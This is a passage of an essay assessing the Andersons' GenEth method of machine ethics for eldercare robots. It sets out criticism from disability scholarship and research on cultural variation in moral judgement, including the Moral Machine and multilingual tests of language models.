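| Minimise harm | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maximise good | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

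The robot warns the patient. Notifying ranks second because it scores one degree lower than warning on autonomy and the same on everything else. Seeking a task, which in practice means leaving the patient alone, ranks third. Warning and notifying both rank above it under a clause that requires an advantage of at least 1 on harm and sets no limit on the loss of autonomy. Leaving scores only 0 on autonomy, which seems odd because it respects the patient's autonomy, but changing the 0 to a 2 wouldn't change the ranking.

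Another clause gives even more weight to preventing immobility. It prefers an action that scores 2 higher on that duty, however much worse the action is for autonomy and even if it causes more harm, as long as it isn't too much worse on commitments and good. This may suit someone who has collapsed, but it might annoy a resident who chooses to sit by the window all afternoon.

Nao's overseer had rated the harm of a missed dose in advance, but none of the ten perceptions in this system records which medicine the patient has refused, or why. As Liao and colleagues describe the system, a refused painkiller and refused insulin lead to the same table. The project's own ethicist developed the seven duties using GenEth and supplied the examples from which the decision tree learned to fill in the table, so the scores don't come from a consensus. Ethicists might all agree on the principle and still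 object to the numbers the robot puts into it.

The promised explanations were also incomplete. Liao and colleagues write that the robot's existing version couldn't explain why it took an action, and they add a way for it to do so. For the warning, the explanation is that preventing one degree of harm outweighs losing one degree of good and one of autonomy. The explanation doesn't yet link the principle back to the ethicists' cases, which they leave for future work.

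In an outside assessment, *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, the University of Liverpool computer scientists Dennis and Fisher (2018) compared GenEth with other systems that reason explicitly about ethics, including one for autonomous weapons and one for unmanned aircraft. They noticed that the features were mixed. The eldercare robot's, for example, include both "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, and something as abstract as "good". Nobody has worked out what makes a feature suitable. They also found that all these systems either gathered their evidence by very simple means or were given it. It is much harder for a robot to detect a threat to somebody's free will than to detect a low battery.

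Dennis and Fisher think a robot may have to ask people what they want and how much they want it before it decides whether to intervene. Their example is a home-support robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if she does, lets her smoke. The eldercare robot could benefit from a similar ability, because its six actions don't include asking "Why not?" after a refusal.

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) took a different approach with a simulated eldercare robot. They borrowed from virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of duties, and gave the robot a "character" that people can adjust to the place where it works, because ethical requirements differ even within a region. The Andersons' method can accommodate some of these differences, since a home could enter its own cases, but the home would then need its own ethicists to judge them.

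### Testing the program against ethicists

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. Anderson and Anderson devised a similar test for ethics, the Ethical Turing Test. A program passes if enough of its answers to a set of dilemmas match an ethicist's.

The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60% were cases from which GenEth had learned its principles, and the rest were new. In the driving domain, for example, the new questions were about a driver slightly over the speed limit and a driver alone on the road who starts to brake for a bale of hay. Five ethicists answered all the questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's.

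One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions, so without the ethicist the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. This is still high, well above the roughly 50% that guessing between two actions would produce.

GenEth always reproduces the verdicts it learned from, so on questions about cases it had already seen, the test shows only whether other ethicists share the verdicts that the project entered. That is useful to know for a proposal that relies on consensus. But only the 11 new questions, out of 28, test whether the principle extends correctly to other cases, and the 88% figure combines both kinds of question.

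Anderson and Anderson point out that a majority of the five ethicists sided with the program on every question, and take this to show a consensus. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and the 17 dissenting answers fell on the other 11. Since no question had more than two dissenters, six of the 11 must have had two and the other five one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on the six questions with two dissenters, which were more than a fifth of the test. The program had a majority on those questions only because the panel included a member of the project.

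The Andersons expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This would help if the ethicists had misread a question. But a question that spells out the features GenEth uses also discourages ethicists from raising a feature GenEth lacks, so any increase in agreement would be weaker evidence for the principle.

The test also didn't involve a robot, so it can't show whether a robot would recognise the situations in the questions or score them properly. No nurses, patients or drivers took part. An answer that matches the ethicists' is correct only if the ethicists are right, which the test doesn't establish.

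In a later test, reported in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, a representative sample of 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether people or GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. This measures how good the reasoning looks to the public, and a model could do well on it while disagreeing with most ethicists. Language models can also handle the sort of case the Andersons started with. In The Hastings Center's *What If AI Could Be a Bioethics Scholar*, a bioethicist describes giving an AI program the case of a patient who refused a low-risk, high-benefit treatment. Within seconds it named the conflicting principles and advised respecting the refusal if the patient was capable of deciding.

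The ethicists in the Andersons' test disagreed most about treatment reconsideration, which asks whether a health care worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the decision as final. Anderson and Anderson play down this disagreement because they think people are less likely to use a machine in such a sensitive domain, and they find the consensus in the other three domains encouraging. Yet when a patient refuses a pill, their eldercare robot warns her that it will tell an overseer, which is hard to distinguish from trying again to change her mind.

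## The case that ethicists' agreement does not fit disabled people

Lillywhite and Wolbring (2019), in *Coverage of ethics within the artificial intelligence and machine learning academic literature*, counted how often academic work on the ethics of AI deals with disabled people. They collected 1,659 abstracts on ethics and AI or machine learning from Scopus and 70 EBSCO databases. They found 54 relevant abstracts that used the word "patient" and 11 that used a term for impairment, disability or deafness. Together, these make up less than 4% of the total. Lillywhite and Wolbring call this a gap because disabled people are often the expected users of these technologies and many of the ethical problems in the literature affect them.

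It also matters that "patient" was the more common word, because most disabled people spend most of their time doing something other than receiving treatment. The Andersons' robots classify the people they serve as patients. A follow-up study, *Coverage of well-being within artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics academic literature* (Lillywhite and Wolbring, 2023), found that 39 of 2,071 abstracts on AI and well-being covered disabled people, as did 48 of 1,055 on robotics and well-being. These abstracts were optimistic and mentioned no harm to disabled people's well-being. They portrayed disabled people as patients, clients or users, and never as people with a stake in governing the technology. *Coverage of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning within Academic Literature, Canadian Newspapers, and Twitter Tweets* lists other ways AI can affect disabled people, such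 as AI outperforming people at work and increasingly autonomous AI judging disabled people.

Counting abstracts can't show that ethicists are wrong about disabled people. A paper on autonomy may reach conclusions that hold for everyone, and some papers discuss disability without mentioning it in the abstract. Critics of the Andersons' proposal also have to show that ethicists who do think about disabled people tend to miss something.

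### What ethicists may fail to notice

Bioethicists and disability activists have argued for decades about assisted suicide, prenatal testing and the rationing of care. In *Why Bioethics Needs a Disability Moral Psychology* (2016), the American philosopher Joseph Stramondo argues that living with a disability changes people's moral psychology, meaning how they perceive moral problems and reason about them. He thinks this is a deeper cause of the conflict than the medical and social models of disability, to which many scholars trace it.

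His main example is physician-assisted suicide. A standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress treats a choice as autonomous if the person understands it well enough and nobody is controlling them. On this view, the typical threat to autonomy is an overbearing doctor, and helping a competent patient who asks to die respects the patient's choice. But most politically active disabled people who have taken a public position oppose the practice. The historian Paul Longmore explained why by describing the case of David Rivlin, who had quadriplegia and used a ventilator. Rivlin died in Michigan in 1989 with a doctor's help and a court's approval. He said his disability was not why he wanted to die. He had tried several times to leave his nursing home and live in the community, but the state did not pay for the support he needed. Longmore called such a choice "a phony autonomy".

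Rivlin's choice could pass the textbook test, which checks for ignorance and interference, because his problem was a lack of decent alternatives. Stramondo argues that disabled people are more likely to notice this. He imagines two philosophers with equally good records looking for jobs, one of whom uses a powered wheelchair. No university discriminates against her, but before each step she has to check that she can get into the room, that her adaptive computer works, that there is transport she can use, and that her attendant is free to help her into a suit for a video interview. Both candidates need access to choose a career, but only she has to keep thinking about it. To show that knowing a principle is not enough to apply it well, Stramondo borrows the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a soccer player who knows the rules of golf perfectly well but may still end up in the rough.

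Stramondo doesn't claim that disabled people share a single moral outlook, which he says would be absurd, and he admits that there is very little empirical research on how their moral thinking differs. This makes his claim easier to defend. He is less convincing when he argues that reason alone can't settle the conflict because people with social power set the standards for a good argument. Longmore's point about Rivlin is itself an argument that a nondisabled reader can follow. Ethicists could presumably learn to look for missing alternatives, and some do. But the Andersons' method depends on what ethicists think of when they judge a case, so it's a problem if they haven't yet learned to do this.

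The eldercare robot also fails to account for what else a patient could have chosen. It scores an action on autonomy mainly by whether the action goes against the patient's wishes. Suppose a resident takes a sedative every night without complaint because the home has nobody on duty to help her to the toilet. She has accepted the pill, so the robot has no refusal to deal with, and nobody would think to enter her case as a difficult one.

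### Experience as knowledge

Jackie Leach Scully, a bioethicist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), makes a related argument about knowledge. Everyone has a body and depends on other people, but she thinks impairment makes this more visible. If so, disabled people know something about autonomy in general as well as about their own lives. Stramondo reports that she also uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of habitus, the habits and assumptions that people absorb from their social surroundings. These seem so obvious that anything that conflicts with them looks absurd. A panel of ethicists may therefore see a disabled person's objection as a mistake when it is actually evidence.

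Slides from UNSW apply this argument to triage, the rationing of critical care. Bioethical debate had shaped guidelines that aimed to save the most lives, judged by clinical outcome. Some underlying health conditions affect that outcome, so considering them is not necessarily unjust in principle. But many disabled people and their organisations worried that hospitals would use the phrase "underlying health conditions" to exclude them. An ethicist could approve the rule without considering how a tired doctor might apply it to a wheelchair user.

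The philosopher Ron Amundson accused biomedical ethicists of a more specific bias, arguing that they treat it as obvious that disability makes life much worse, and explain away disabled people who report otherwise. Mukherjee's *If Not Now Then When* describes a well-known "disability paradox", in which outside observers, including doctors and ethicists, rate disabled people's quality of life lower than disabled people do. Mukherjee discusses it in connection with Hickson, a disabled Black man whose hospital said that invasive treatment would have been pointless and cruel. Bioethicists who debated the case on their mailing lists disagreed about which features mattered. Some saw a familiar story of discrimination, some focused on medical futility and on why he had an interim guardian, and others focused on a recording in which a doctor commented on his quality of life.

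This bias could distort a care robot's scores in either direction. Someone who thinks life with an impairment is very bad may overstate the harm of refusing a drug that reduces the impairment, and may understate the value of a drug that only keeps a disabled patient alive.

Ethicists can also write a bad rule without being biased. The disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson uses the word "misfit" for what happens when a body meets surroundings that don't suit it. Nothing need be wrong with either the body or the surroundings, and a person who misfits in one building may fit well in the next. Here, the word covers any mismatch between a person and the arrangements they have to live with, including a robot's rules. A rule may suit nearly everyone in a care home but not the resident it affects most.

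### When a robot helps against someone's wishes

Paternalism is interfering with people against their will for their own good. Ableism is treating typical bodies and minds as the standard and disabled people as lesser for departing from it. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) defines ableist paternalism as paternalism whose only justification is that the person is disabled. Such paternalism comes from the assumption that disabled people need help and don't really know what they want.

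Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, an older woman whose recent stroke has affected her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. She dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself. Ghosh and colleagues think imposing the robot on her would be paternalistic, as would each alert it sent without her consent.

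María objects to having an overseer at all. The Andersons' robot weighs harm against autonomy only after it has been assigned a patient and an overseer, and it then decides only whether to contact the overseer. Its seven duties do not cover María's objection, and leaving the house is not among its six possible actions.

Ghosh and colleagues use the term "robot-mediated" paternalism because robots have no intentions of their own, so one has to judge their behaviour together with the human decisions behind it. The definition covers both a robot's purpose and how it pursues that purpose. A person might object to a robot that promotes healthy eating, or might welcome that aim but object when the robot reports her for skipping lunch. The interference can also be physical. For example, a robotic wheelchair may be able to override its user's steering.

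But Ghosh and colleagues don't say what should happen if María and Matthew can't agree. They ask whether Matthew should leave her alone even at the risk of another stroke, and they accept that good care sometimes overrides a person's decision, as caregivers of people with dementia find. They planned a checklist of questions for designers and ruled out recommendations meant to fit every case. That may be wise, but a robot can't act on a list of questions when María has just refused her pill. The Andersons could fairly say that they are at least trying to answer the question Ghosh and colleagues leave open.

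Critics of robotics for autistic people object to its goal. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) finds that the medical model was the most common model of disability in the human-robot interaction research it surveyed. Earlier psychologists built on studies of whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute thoughts to others, and concluded that autistic children lack it. The paper also cites Williams (2021) in describing how researchers give human-like robots the role of mentor, to diagnose autistic people or help them towards "humanness".

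If a robot has a duty to maximise good, and its designers count eye contact as a good, it could follow that duty perfectly and still make an autistic child miserable. Adding a duty to respect autonomy would help only if the child could say no in a way the robot recognised.

### What disabled Australians said

So far the critics have mostly argued from single cases. *Automating Misrecognition* (Scully, van Toorn and Gendera, 2025), a small Australian study, compared how disabled and nondisabled people thought about automated decisions. In 2021 Australia had intended to use algorithmic profiling to plan people's support under its National Disability Insurance Scheme. The researchers had already studied that proposal and wanted to know which problems people without technical expertise would identify.

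They held eight discussion groups, each lasting about ninety minutes. Four groups each had six people who identified as disabled, two each had six members of the public who did not, and two each had three experts. The groups discussed one or more of four fictional scenarios: automated surveillance of an older person with dementia, a computerised assessment for disability support, AI that evaluates job applicants, and an automated decision about whether a child needs protection. The facilitator changed details of a scenario during the discussion to find out which changes altered people's judgement.

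In Scully and colleagues' study, all four disabled groups said that autonomous systems would fail to recognise them properly. They said that diagnostic categories don't capture how differently people experience a disability, and one woman who had faced an automated assessment said that "none of these questions fitted". They also said that the systems have no place for what people know about their own bodies, and that people want another person to acknowledge them as individuals. The nondisabled groups made only one remark about the diversity of disability and one about wanting recognition from a human being.

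Scully and colleagues connect the complaint about ignored knowledge to epistemic injustice, which means wronging people as knowers, for example by believing them less because of the group they belong to. Human assessors do this too. One participant said that staff at Centrelink, Australia's social security agency, had told him there was nothing wrong with him, although he had lived with depression and anxiety all his life. A program can ignore people in another way, because what they say has to fit its existing categories.

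These findings support Stramondo's claim that disabled people notice different moral features, and he had said that such evidence was scarce. But only 24 disabled people and 12 nondisabled members of the public took part, so the complaint that the questions didn't fit had twice as many chances to come up among the disabled participants. Many of them had also been through official assessments, and anyone who has filled in many benefit forms might make the same complaint. None of the scenarios involved a robot with an ethical principle.

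The disabled participants also disagreed with each other. Some wanted a person involved in every assessment, because a computer can't pick up on some aspects of disability. Others wanted no person involved. One said she knew many people who needed support and didn't get it because a Centrelink worker disliked them. Another hoped that a computer would not judge anyone by appearance or voice. The man with depression said of being assessed by a machine, "It can't be any worse". Most participants, disabled and nondisabled alike, preferred a mixture of human and machine, with stronger laws.

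This could partly support the Andersons' position. An explicit principle involves no personal dislike, and if it leads to different treatment for two residents, someone can look up the reason. But it still could not accommodate an answer that its designers hadn't anticipated, which was one of the main complaints.

Scully also contributed to a second Australian study, *This robot is dictating her next steps in life* (2025), which examined how disabled people tell more just uses of technology from less just ones. Self-determination, caring relationships, the recognition of identity, and the political and economic reasons for automating influenced their judgements most. The Andersons' robot has a duty of autonomy that covers part of self-determination. It has no duty concerned with whether the home bought it to save on staff, because the Andersons treat that as a question about how people should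 use machines. The participants apparently didn't separate that question so neatly from how a machine should behave.

### One refusal, two sets of numbers

Such a disagreement could change what a robot does. In an invented example, a man with a spinal cord injury refuses the muscle relaxant he takes for leg spasms. His doctor has recorded that missing a dose does one degree of harm and loses one degree of benefit. Notifying the overseer therefore scores (1, 1, −1) on harm, benefit and autonomy, and not notifying scores (−1, −1, 1), a difference of (2, 2, −2). Under GenEth's medication principle, notifying is preferable whenever the difference on harm is at least 1, so the robot notifies the overseer.

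The man denies that missing the dose harms him. He relies on the stiffness in his legs when he moves from his bed to his chair, and the drug makes his legs give way. He agrees that the drug would make his evening more comfortable, so he would not change the score for benefit. On his view, both actions score 0 on harm, and the difference becomes (0, 2, −2). This is the same as for the resident who skipped her diuretic before the coach trip, so the robot leaves him alone.

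Only the entry for harm has changed. He may be wrong, since untreated spasms can damage skin and joints over time, and his doctor has probably seen more such damage than he has. But the doctor may never have had to get out of that bed. The robot receives one number, with no record of which of them supplied it.

The eldercare robot's response to "persistent immobility" raises the same problem. If the robot looks for changes in posture, it will needlessly keep interrupting a woman who sits in her wheelchair and reads all afternoon. If it looks for movement around the room instead, she will seem active when she drives her powered chair about all day, even if she hasn't shifted her weight for hours and is at risk of a pressure sore. The robot's designers would need to know what counts as immobility for her, which depends partly on her habits and medical needs.

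"No interaction" has similar difficulties. A Deaf resident may not hear a reminder, and a resident who talks through a speech device may need a minute to compose her reply. The ethicists were probably right that a robot should report a patient who doesn't respond, but the robot would wrongly classify these two residents as not responding.

### Where a misfit gets in

*Definition drives design* (2023) argues that bias against disabled people can come from a series of design decisions that each look harmless alone. The Andersons' method involves several such decisions. Someone chooses the panel of ethicists, the cases they judge, the features that describe those cases, and the values (the scores a robot gives those features in a real situation). Fixing a misfit in one of these decisions may not fix misfits in the others.

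Who sits on the panel affects what its members notice. Stramondo suggests making bioethicists' workplaces accessible, recruiting disabled students and academics through affirmative action, and teaching the history of the disability movement. He also recommends memoirs such as Harriet McBride Johnson's, which has a chapter on her conversations with Peter Singer about infant euthanasia. Her disagreement with Singer is especially relevant here because he has defended the idea of moral expertise.

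A more varied panel might agree less often. The American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) asked an expert panel about statements on AI and disability, and AFB's *Appendix D* lists those on which the members did not reach consensus. It warns that some members may simply have interpreted a statement differently or expected a different future. Still, if including disabled people turned settled cases into disputed ones, the Andersons' proposal would have fewer agreed cases to draw on. That would be a drawback, but if the original agreement depended on leaving disabled people out, it was less valuable than it seemed.

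Even a good panel of ethicists can judge only the cases it is given. GenEth's medication cases are about refused and ignored reminders. They don't include the woman who accepts a sedative because the home has no night staff, or María, who doesn't want the robot. An ethicist who has never met anyone in their position could judge every case in the program correctly without noticing that these two are missing.

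Even when a case reaches the program, the features that describe it may leave out what matters. The "autonomy" feature can record that a man refused his muscle relaxant, but not that he knows from experience what the drug does to his legs. The duty to maximise good won't protect an autistic child from a robot whose designers have mistaken ordinary behaviour for good behaviour.

The values a car records can be wrong even if the ethicists have done everything else well. In one of the Andersons' driving cases, the car should take control because the driver hasn't begun to brake for a pedestrian. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, Moura's brief for an American disability rights group, warns of bias in driverless cars' pedestrian-detection software and of too few disabled people in the data developers use to train and test it. If the software fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair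 as a pedestrian, the car will record no imminent harm and drive on, even if its principle requires it to protect people above everything else.

### Can new cases correct the rule?

The Andersons' best reply is that new cases can correct a principle. On this view, the critics have supplied useful cases to add.

Suppose ethicists have entered into GenEth the judgment that a robot should notify the overseer about a refused dose of insulin, with a difference of (2, 2, −2). Someone then enters the muscle relaxant case with the doctor's scores, which give the same difference, but with the verdict that the robot should not notify. GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the user to resolve it. The user might add a feature for the patient's experience of how the drug affects him, and the revised principle could then protect other people who know their medicines well. Few care homes learn from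 complaints this systematically, so a nurse who misjudges one resident may misjudge the next in the same way without anyone noticing.

This deals well with missing cases and fairly well with missing features. It helps less with the panel, because the contradiction arises only if someone enters the verdict that the man was right to refuse. If the ethicists side with his doctor, the new case agrees with the old one and the program has no contradiction to flag. Adding more cases wouldn't help if the same people judged them the same way.

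The reply also fails when the problem lies in the scores given to the principle. If someone enters the muscle relaxant case with the man's own scores, GenEth's principle already gives the answer he wants, so the case doesn't change the principle. The next evening, his robot will still receive the doctor's estimate of harm and report him. To prevent this, somebody would have to change the estimate in his record or let him supply his own, and GenEth's cases can't settle whether he should have that right.

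## The case that ethics varies too much between societies

The Andersons work in Connecticut, and they took their first ethical judgments about medical cases from a discussion by two American philosophers. An ethicist in Jakarta or Lagos might judge the same case of a patient refusing pills differently, and the Andersons don't report checking.

The modest version of this objection is that ethicists from a few countries will mistake what they agree on for what everyone agrees on. On this view, there may be right answers, but too narrow a group is looking for them. Computing research has a similar problem. In *Disability Across Cultures*, Phutane and Vashistha (2025) cite reviews of two leading conferences, which found that 73% and 84% of papers relied on Western participants, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population.

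A relativist makes a stronger objection, that there is no general answer for ethicists to agree on. Including ethicists from Jakarta and Lagos wouldn't answer this objection. Even if they all agreed, a relativist could say they had absorbed their profession's culture. Evidence that moral judgements vary is enough to make the weaker objection worrying, but relativism needs a further argument about what the variation means.

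### Forty million decisions about a crash

The best-known study of this variation used the Moral Machine, a game that researchers put online in June 2016. In the game, a driverless car is about to crash and will kill one of two groups of characters, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

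Players saw 13 dilemmas in a session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six contrasts, two dilemmas for each: men and women, young and old, fit and less fit, high and low status, humans and pets, and more and fewer lives. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much each of these nine factors changed a character's chance of survival. The strongest preferences worldwide were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to save young characters than old ones.

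Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their scores were, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some former French territories. The preferences for saving the young and for saving high-status characters were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also had a stronger preference for saving women and fit people, and a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers were each about as strong in all three clusters.

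These differences are mostly in how strongly people prefer an outcome, not in which outcome they prefer. They could still matter to someone writing rules. In 2017 an official German commission said that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age. The game's results suggest that this rule would meet more resistance in Brazil than in Japan.

Some of the variation may reflect circumstances more than basic values. Players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they were used to people breaking such rules without punishment. The players were also self-selected, and the researchers think they resembled internet users interested in driverless cars.

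The study is weak evidence against the Andersons' position in particular. It surveyed the public rather than ethicists, it asked about the kind of rare disasters that the Andersons consider unfair tests of their field, and disability was not one of its nine factors. But it suggests that societies can share a list of considerations and still weigh them differently, which is relevant because a GenEth principle determines how considerations are weighed.

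### Opinions as a test of ethics

Some researchers have proposed using such dilemmas to measure how ethical a machine is. LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that this can't work. Scoring a car by how closely it matches the Moral Machine's players measures its agreement with them. Their answers show what they say they want a car to do, and it doesn't follow that the car ought to do it. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed right answers to score against, because philosophers design them to bring out conflicts between theories.

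LaCroix and Luccioni add that marking any answer as correct assumes there are moral facts, which many philosophers deny. Some think "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while others think all moral claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't take a side, but they would rather people stopped calling systems ethical and asked whose values the systems follow.

Awad and colleagues presented their data as a description of opinion, as LaCroix and Luccioni acknowledge, so the criticism applies mainly to later uses of the data. It also applies to the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test, which scored GenEth by how often it agreed with five ethicists. The Andersons would have to argue that ethicists' opinions are better evidence of what is right than those of people playing a game. But the criticism gives relativists little support, because it would also rule out inferring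 from disagreement among millions of people that there is no right answer.

### The same case in another language

A companion robot that runs on a language model may speak Hindi to one resident and English to another. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether a model's moral judgements change with the language.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested 13 models on 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum, where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese. To find out why verdicts change, the researchers separately varied the language of the dilemma and that of the model's written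 reasoning. Among the nine models that could handle all four combinations, changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, and changing the dilemma's language shifted them by 3.5.

Li and colleagues also had to split respect for authority in two, because the Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about institutions. Confucian ethics has separate words for the two kinds, *xiào* for duty to one's parents and *zhōng* for loyalty to institutions. A care robot with a single "authority" score would not distinguish a daughter's authority from a doctor's.

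*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that language models adapt to local morality. The researchers tested 13 models, all available for anyone to download, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of their four sets of dilemmas came with separate judgements from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.75 against English speakers' judgements, 0.62 against Chinese speakers', 0.47 against Arabic speakers' and 0.32 against Hindi speakers'. On dilemmas that Chinese annotators had judged, the models did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

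Farid and colleagues also found that the best model's explanations relied mainly on consequences in five languages and mainly on duty only in Hindi. So a resident who switches to Hindi may get a different answer from her robot, but not necessarily one that Hindi speakers would accept. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better than the ones in these studies, but consistency across languages wouldn't be enough, because a model could give everyone the same American answer.

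### What counts as an insult

Disabled people's own judgements of what is ableist also differ between countries. Phutane and Vashistha took 100 social media comments, 85 of them ableist and 15 not, and translated them into formal and casual Hindi. They asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate how ableist the comments were from 0 to 10. The two groups agreed about openly hateful comments but disagreed about others, with each group rating some comments as more ableist than the other group did.

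| Comment | Disabled people in India | Disabled people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| "All people with disabilities are defective" | 9.56 | 9.11 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 8.13 | 0.67 |
| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 1.63 | 5.28 |
| A remark calling someone with ADHD a "superhero" | 2.40 | 6.89 |

Americans found the compliments condescending, while Indians mostly thought the speaker meant well. But Indians rated the ableist comments more harshly overall, with an average of about 7.0 compared with the Americans' 6.5. Each comment had only three to five raters per group, so the averages for single comments are rough.

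The American models averaged 8.56 on the ableist comments, well above either group of people. The Indian models averaged 6.10, although two of the four came close to the Indian participants. The American models also gave lower ratings in Hindi. They rated "What is wrong with you?" 8.32 for toxicity in English and 3.17 in Hindi, whereas Indian participants' ratings didn't change significantly with the language. Telling the models to consider the Indian context didn't significantly change most models' ratings.

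Phutane and Vashistha use the Indian participants' ratings as the correct answers when judging the models. Yet they write that these participants overlooked the infantilising tone of some compliments, which implies the tone was there. Even researchers who warn against judging across cultures find it hard to avoid. Perhaps both groups think it wrong to belittle people but disagree about whether a stranger's praise does so. If so, some of the disagreement is about what the speaker meant.

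### Who should hear about the pill?

A care robot has to make similar judgements about autonomy, family and privacy. Menon, Carta and colleagues, in *Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*, write that discussion of AI ethics in Britain stresses autonomy and individual decisions, while in China it centres on binding regulation and the interests of private stakeholders. Within Britain, older people worry more about data privacy. Menon and colleagues think people may well share principles such as privacy, obedience and safety but rank them differently when they conflict, for example when someone wants privacy in a slippery bathroom but needs the robot's help. The national contrast is about public debate, though, so it doesn't reveal much about what individual older people in China want.

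Two invented cases show how such differences could affect GenEth's medication principle. Two women in different homes each skip a diuretic before an outing, which loses a small benefit and does no harm. In each home, the robot's overseer is the woman's daughter. The first woman considers her pills her own business, so telling her daughter would breach her privacy. The difference between telling and keeping quiet is (0, 2, −2) on harm, benefit and autonomy, as it was for the resident who skipped hers before the coach trip, so the robot keeps quiet. The second woman makes decisions about her health with her children and wants her daughter to know. Telling the daughter respects the mother's autonomy in this case, which makes the difference (0, 2, 2), so the robot tells her.

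The same principle applies to both women, and the difference lies in what they want. Much cultural variation is probably like this, and the Andersons can accept it without giving up general principles. They would still need someone to ask each woman what she wants, since a robot that guessed from her nationality would often be wrong.

The case is harder if the second woman doesn't want her daughter told, but her neighbours think children have a duty to look after their parents and can't do so if they aren't told. Local ethicists might add a duty to involve the family and decide that the robot should tell the daughter. Ethicists elsewhere might accept that duty and score both actions as the local ethicists did, but decide that the robot should keep quiet. Anderson and Anderson point out that GenEth can show whether a disagreement is over which features matter, how far each is present or how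 much weight each deserves. Here it would show that the two groups weigh the woman's wishes and her family's role differently, but not which group was right.

### Does disagreement show that nobody is right?

In their short published reply to relativism, the Andersons point to ethicists' agreement on particular cases. They think people overlook this agreement, just as good news gets overlooked when newspapers focus on disasters. Ethicists can agree on a case without sharing a theory, as they do about the refused insulin.

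That is plausible, but it doesn't refute relativism, because a relativist can accept that people with a similar education agree. It also doesn't address the modest objection that the agreement may not extend beyond the ethicists the Andersons had in mind. In 2018 Anderson and Anderson still wrote that a consensus was likely to emerge in many areas. Someone could test this by giving GenEth's cases to ethicists in a dozen countries, which would cost much less than building a robot.

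The Andersons have also argued directly against relativism. If right and wrong depended on what a society approves, nobody could criticise a society that approved of slavery. A relativist also couldn't recommend tolerance to everyone, since tolerance would be good only where people already valued it. They think relativists are impressed by the different customs of different societies and by the hard issues ethicists haven't yet resolved, but that neither supports relativism.

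A determined relativist could accept the unwelcome consequence shown by the argument about slavery. But it is particularly unwelcome for anyone who also thinks that ethicists' rules fail disabled people. Phutane and Vashistha report that many people in India see disability as a personal tragedy, a moral failure or the result of a past life. Their disabled participants strongly rejected pity. If the society's view settles what is right, those participants are mistaken until they persuade enough of their neighbours. Relativism about individuals avoids this result, but then the neighbours are right by their own standards too, which leaves open whose standards a robot should follow when it has to act.

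The Andersons would respect customs that raise no ethical concern but would not tolerate unethical practices. Telling a daughter about her mother's pills could be either. Where people expect it, it may be as innocent as asking after someone's health, but it may also deprive the mother of a decision that should be hers. The distinction between customs and ethics helps only after someone has classified the practice, and ethicists from different countries may classify it differently.

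### A separate principle for each place

One compromise is to learn principles locally. GenEth starts without features or duties, so ethicists in Nairobi could enter their own cases and get a different principle from the one learned in Connecticut. People who reject relativism can accept this too, because the right way to treat people may depend on what they expect and what help they have.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes another way to adapt a robot. In its simulation, a resident confirms a medication reminder but doesn't take the pill. The robot can report this to a care worker, only record it, or remind her again. One of its rules requires it to report, but it may break a rule if stored expert opinions support doing so and it suits the robot's "character", which consists of settings for autonomy, well-being and willingness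 to take risks. A home that values autonomy highly could turn up that setting, making the robot readier to record the missed dose and leave the resident alone.

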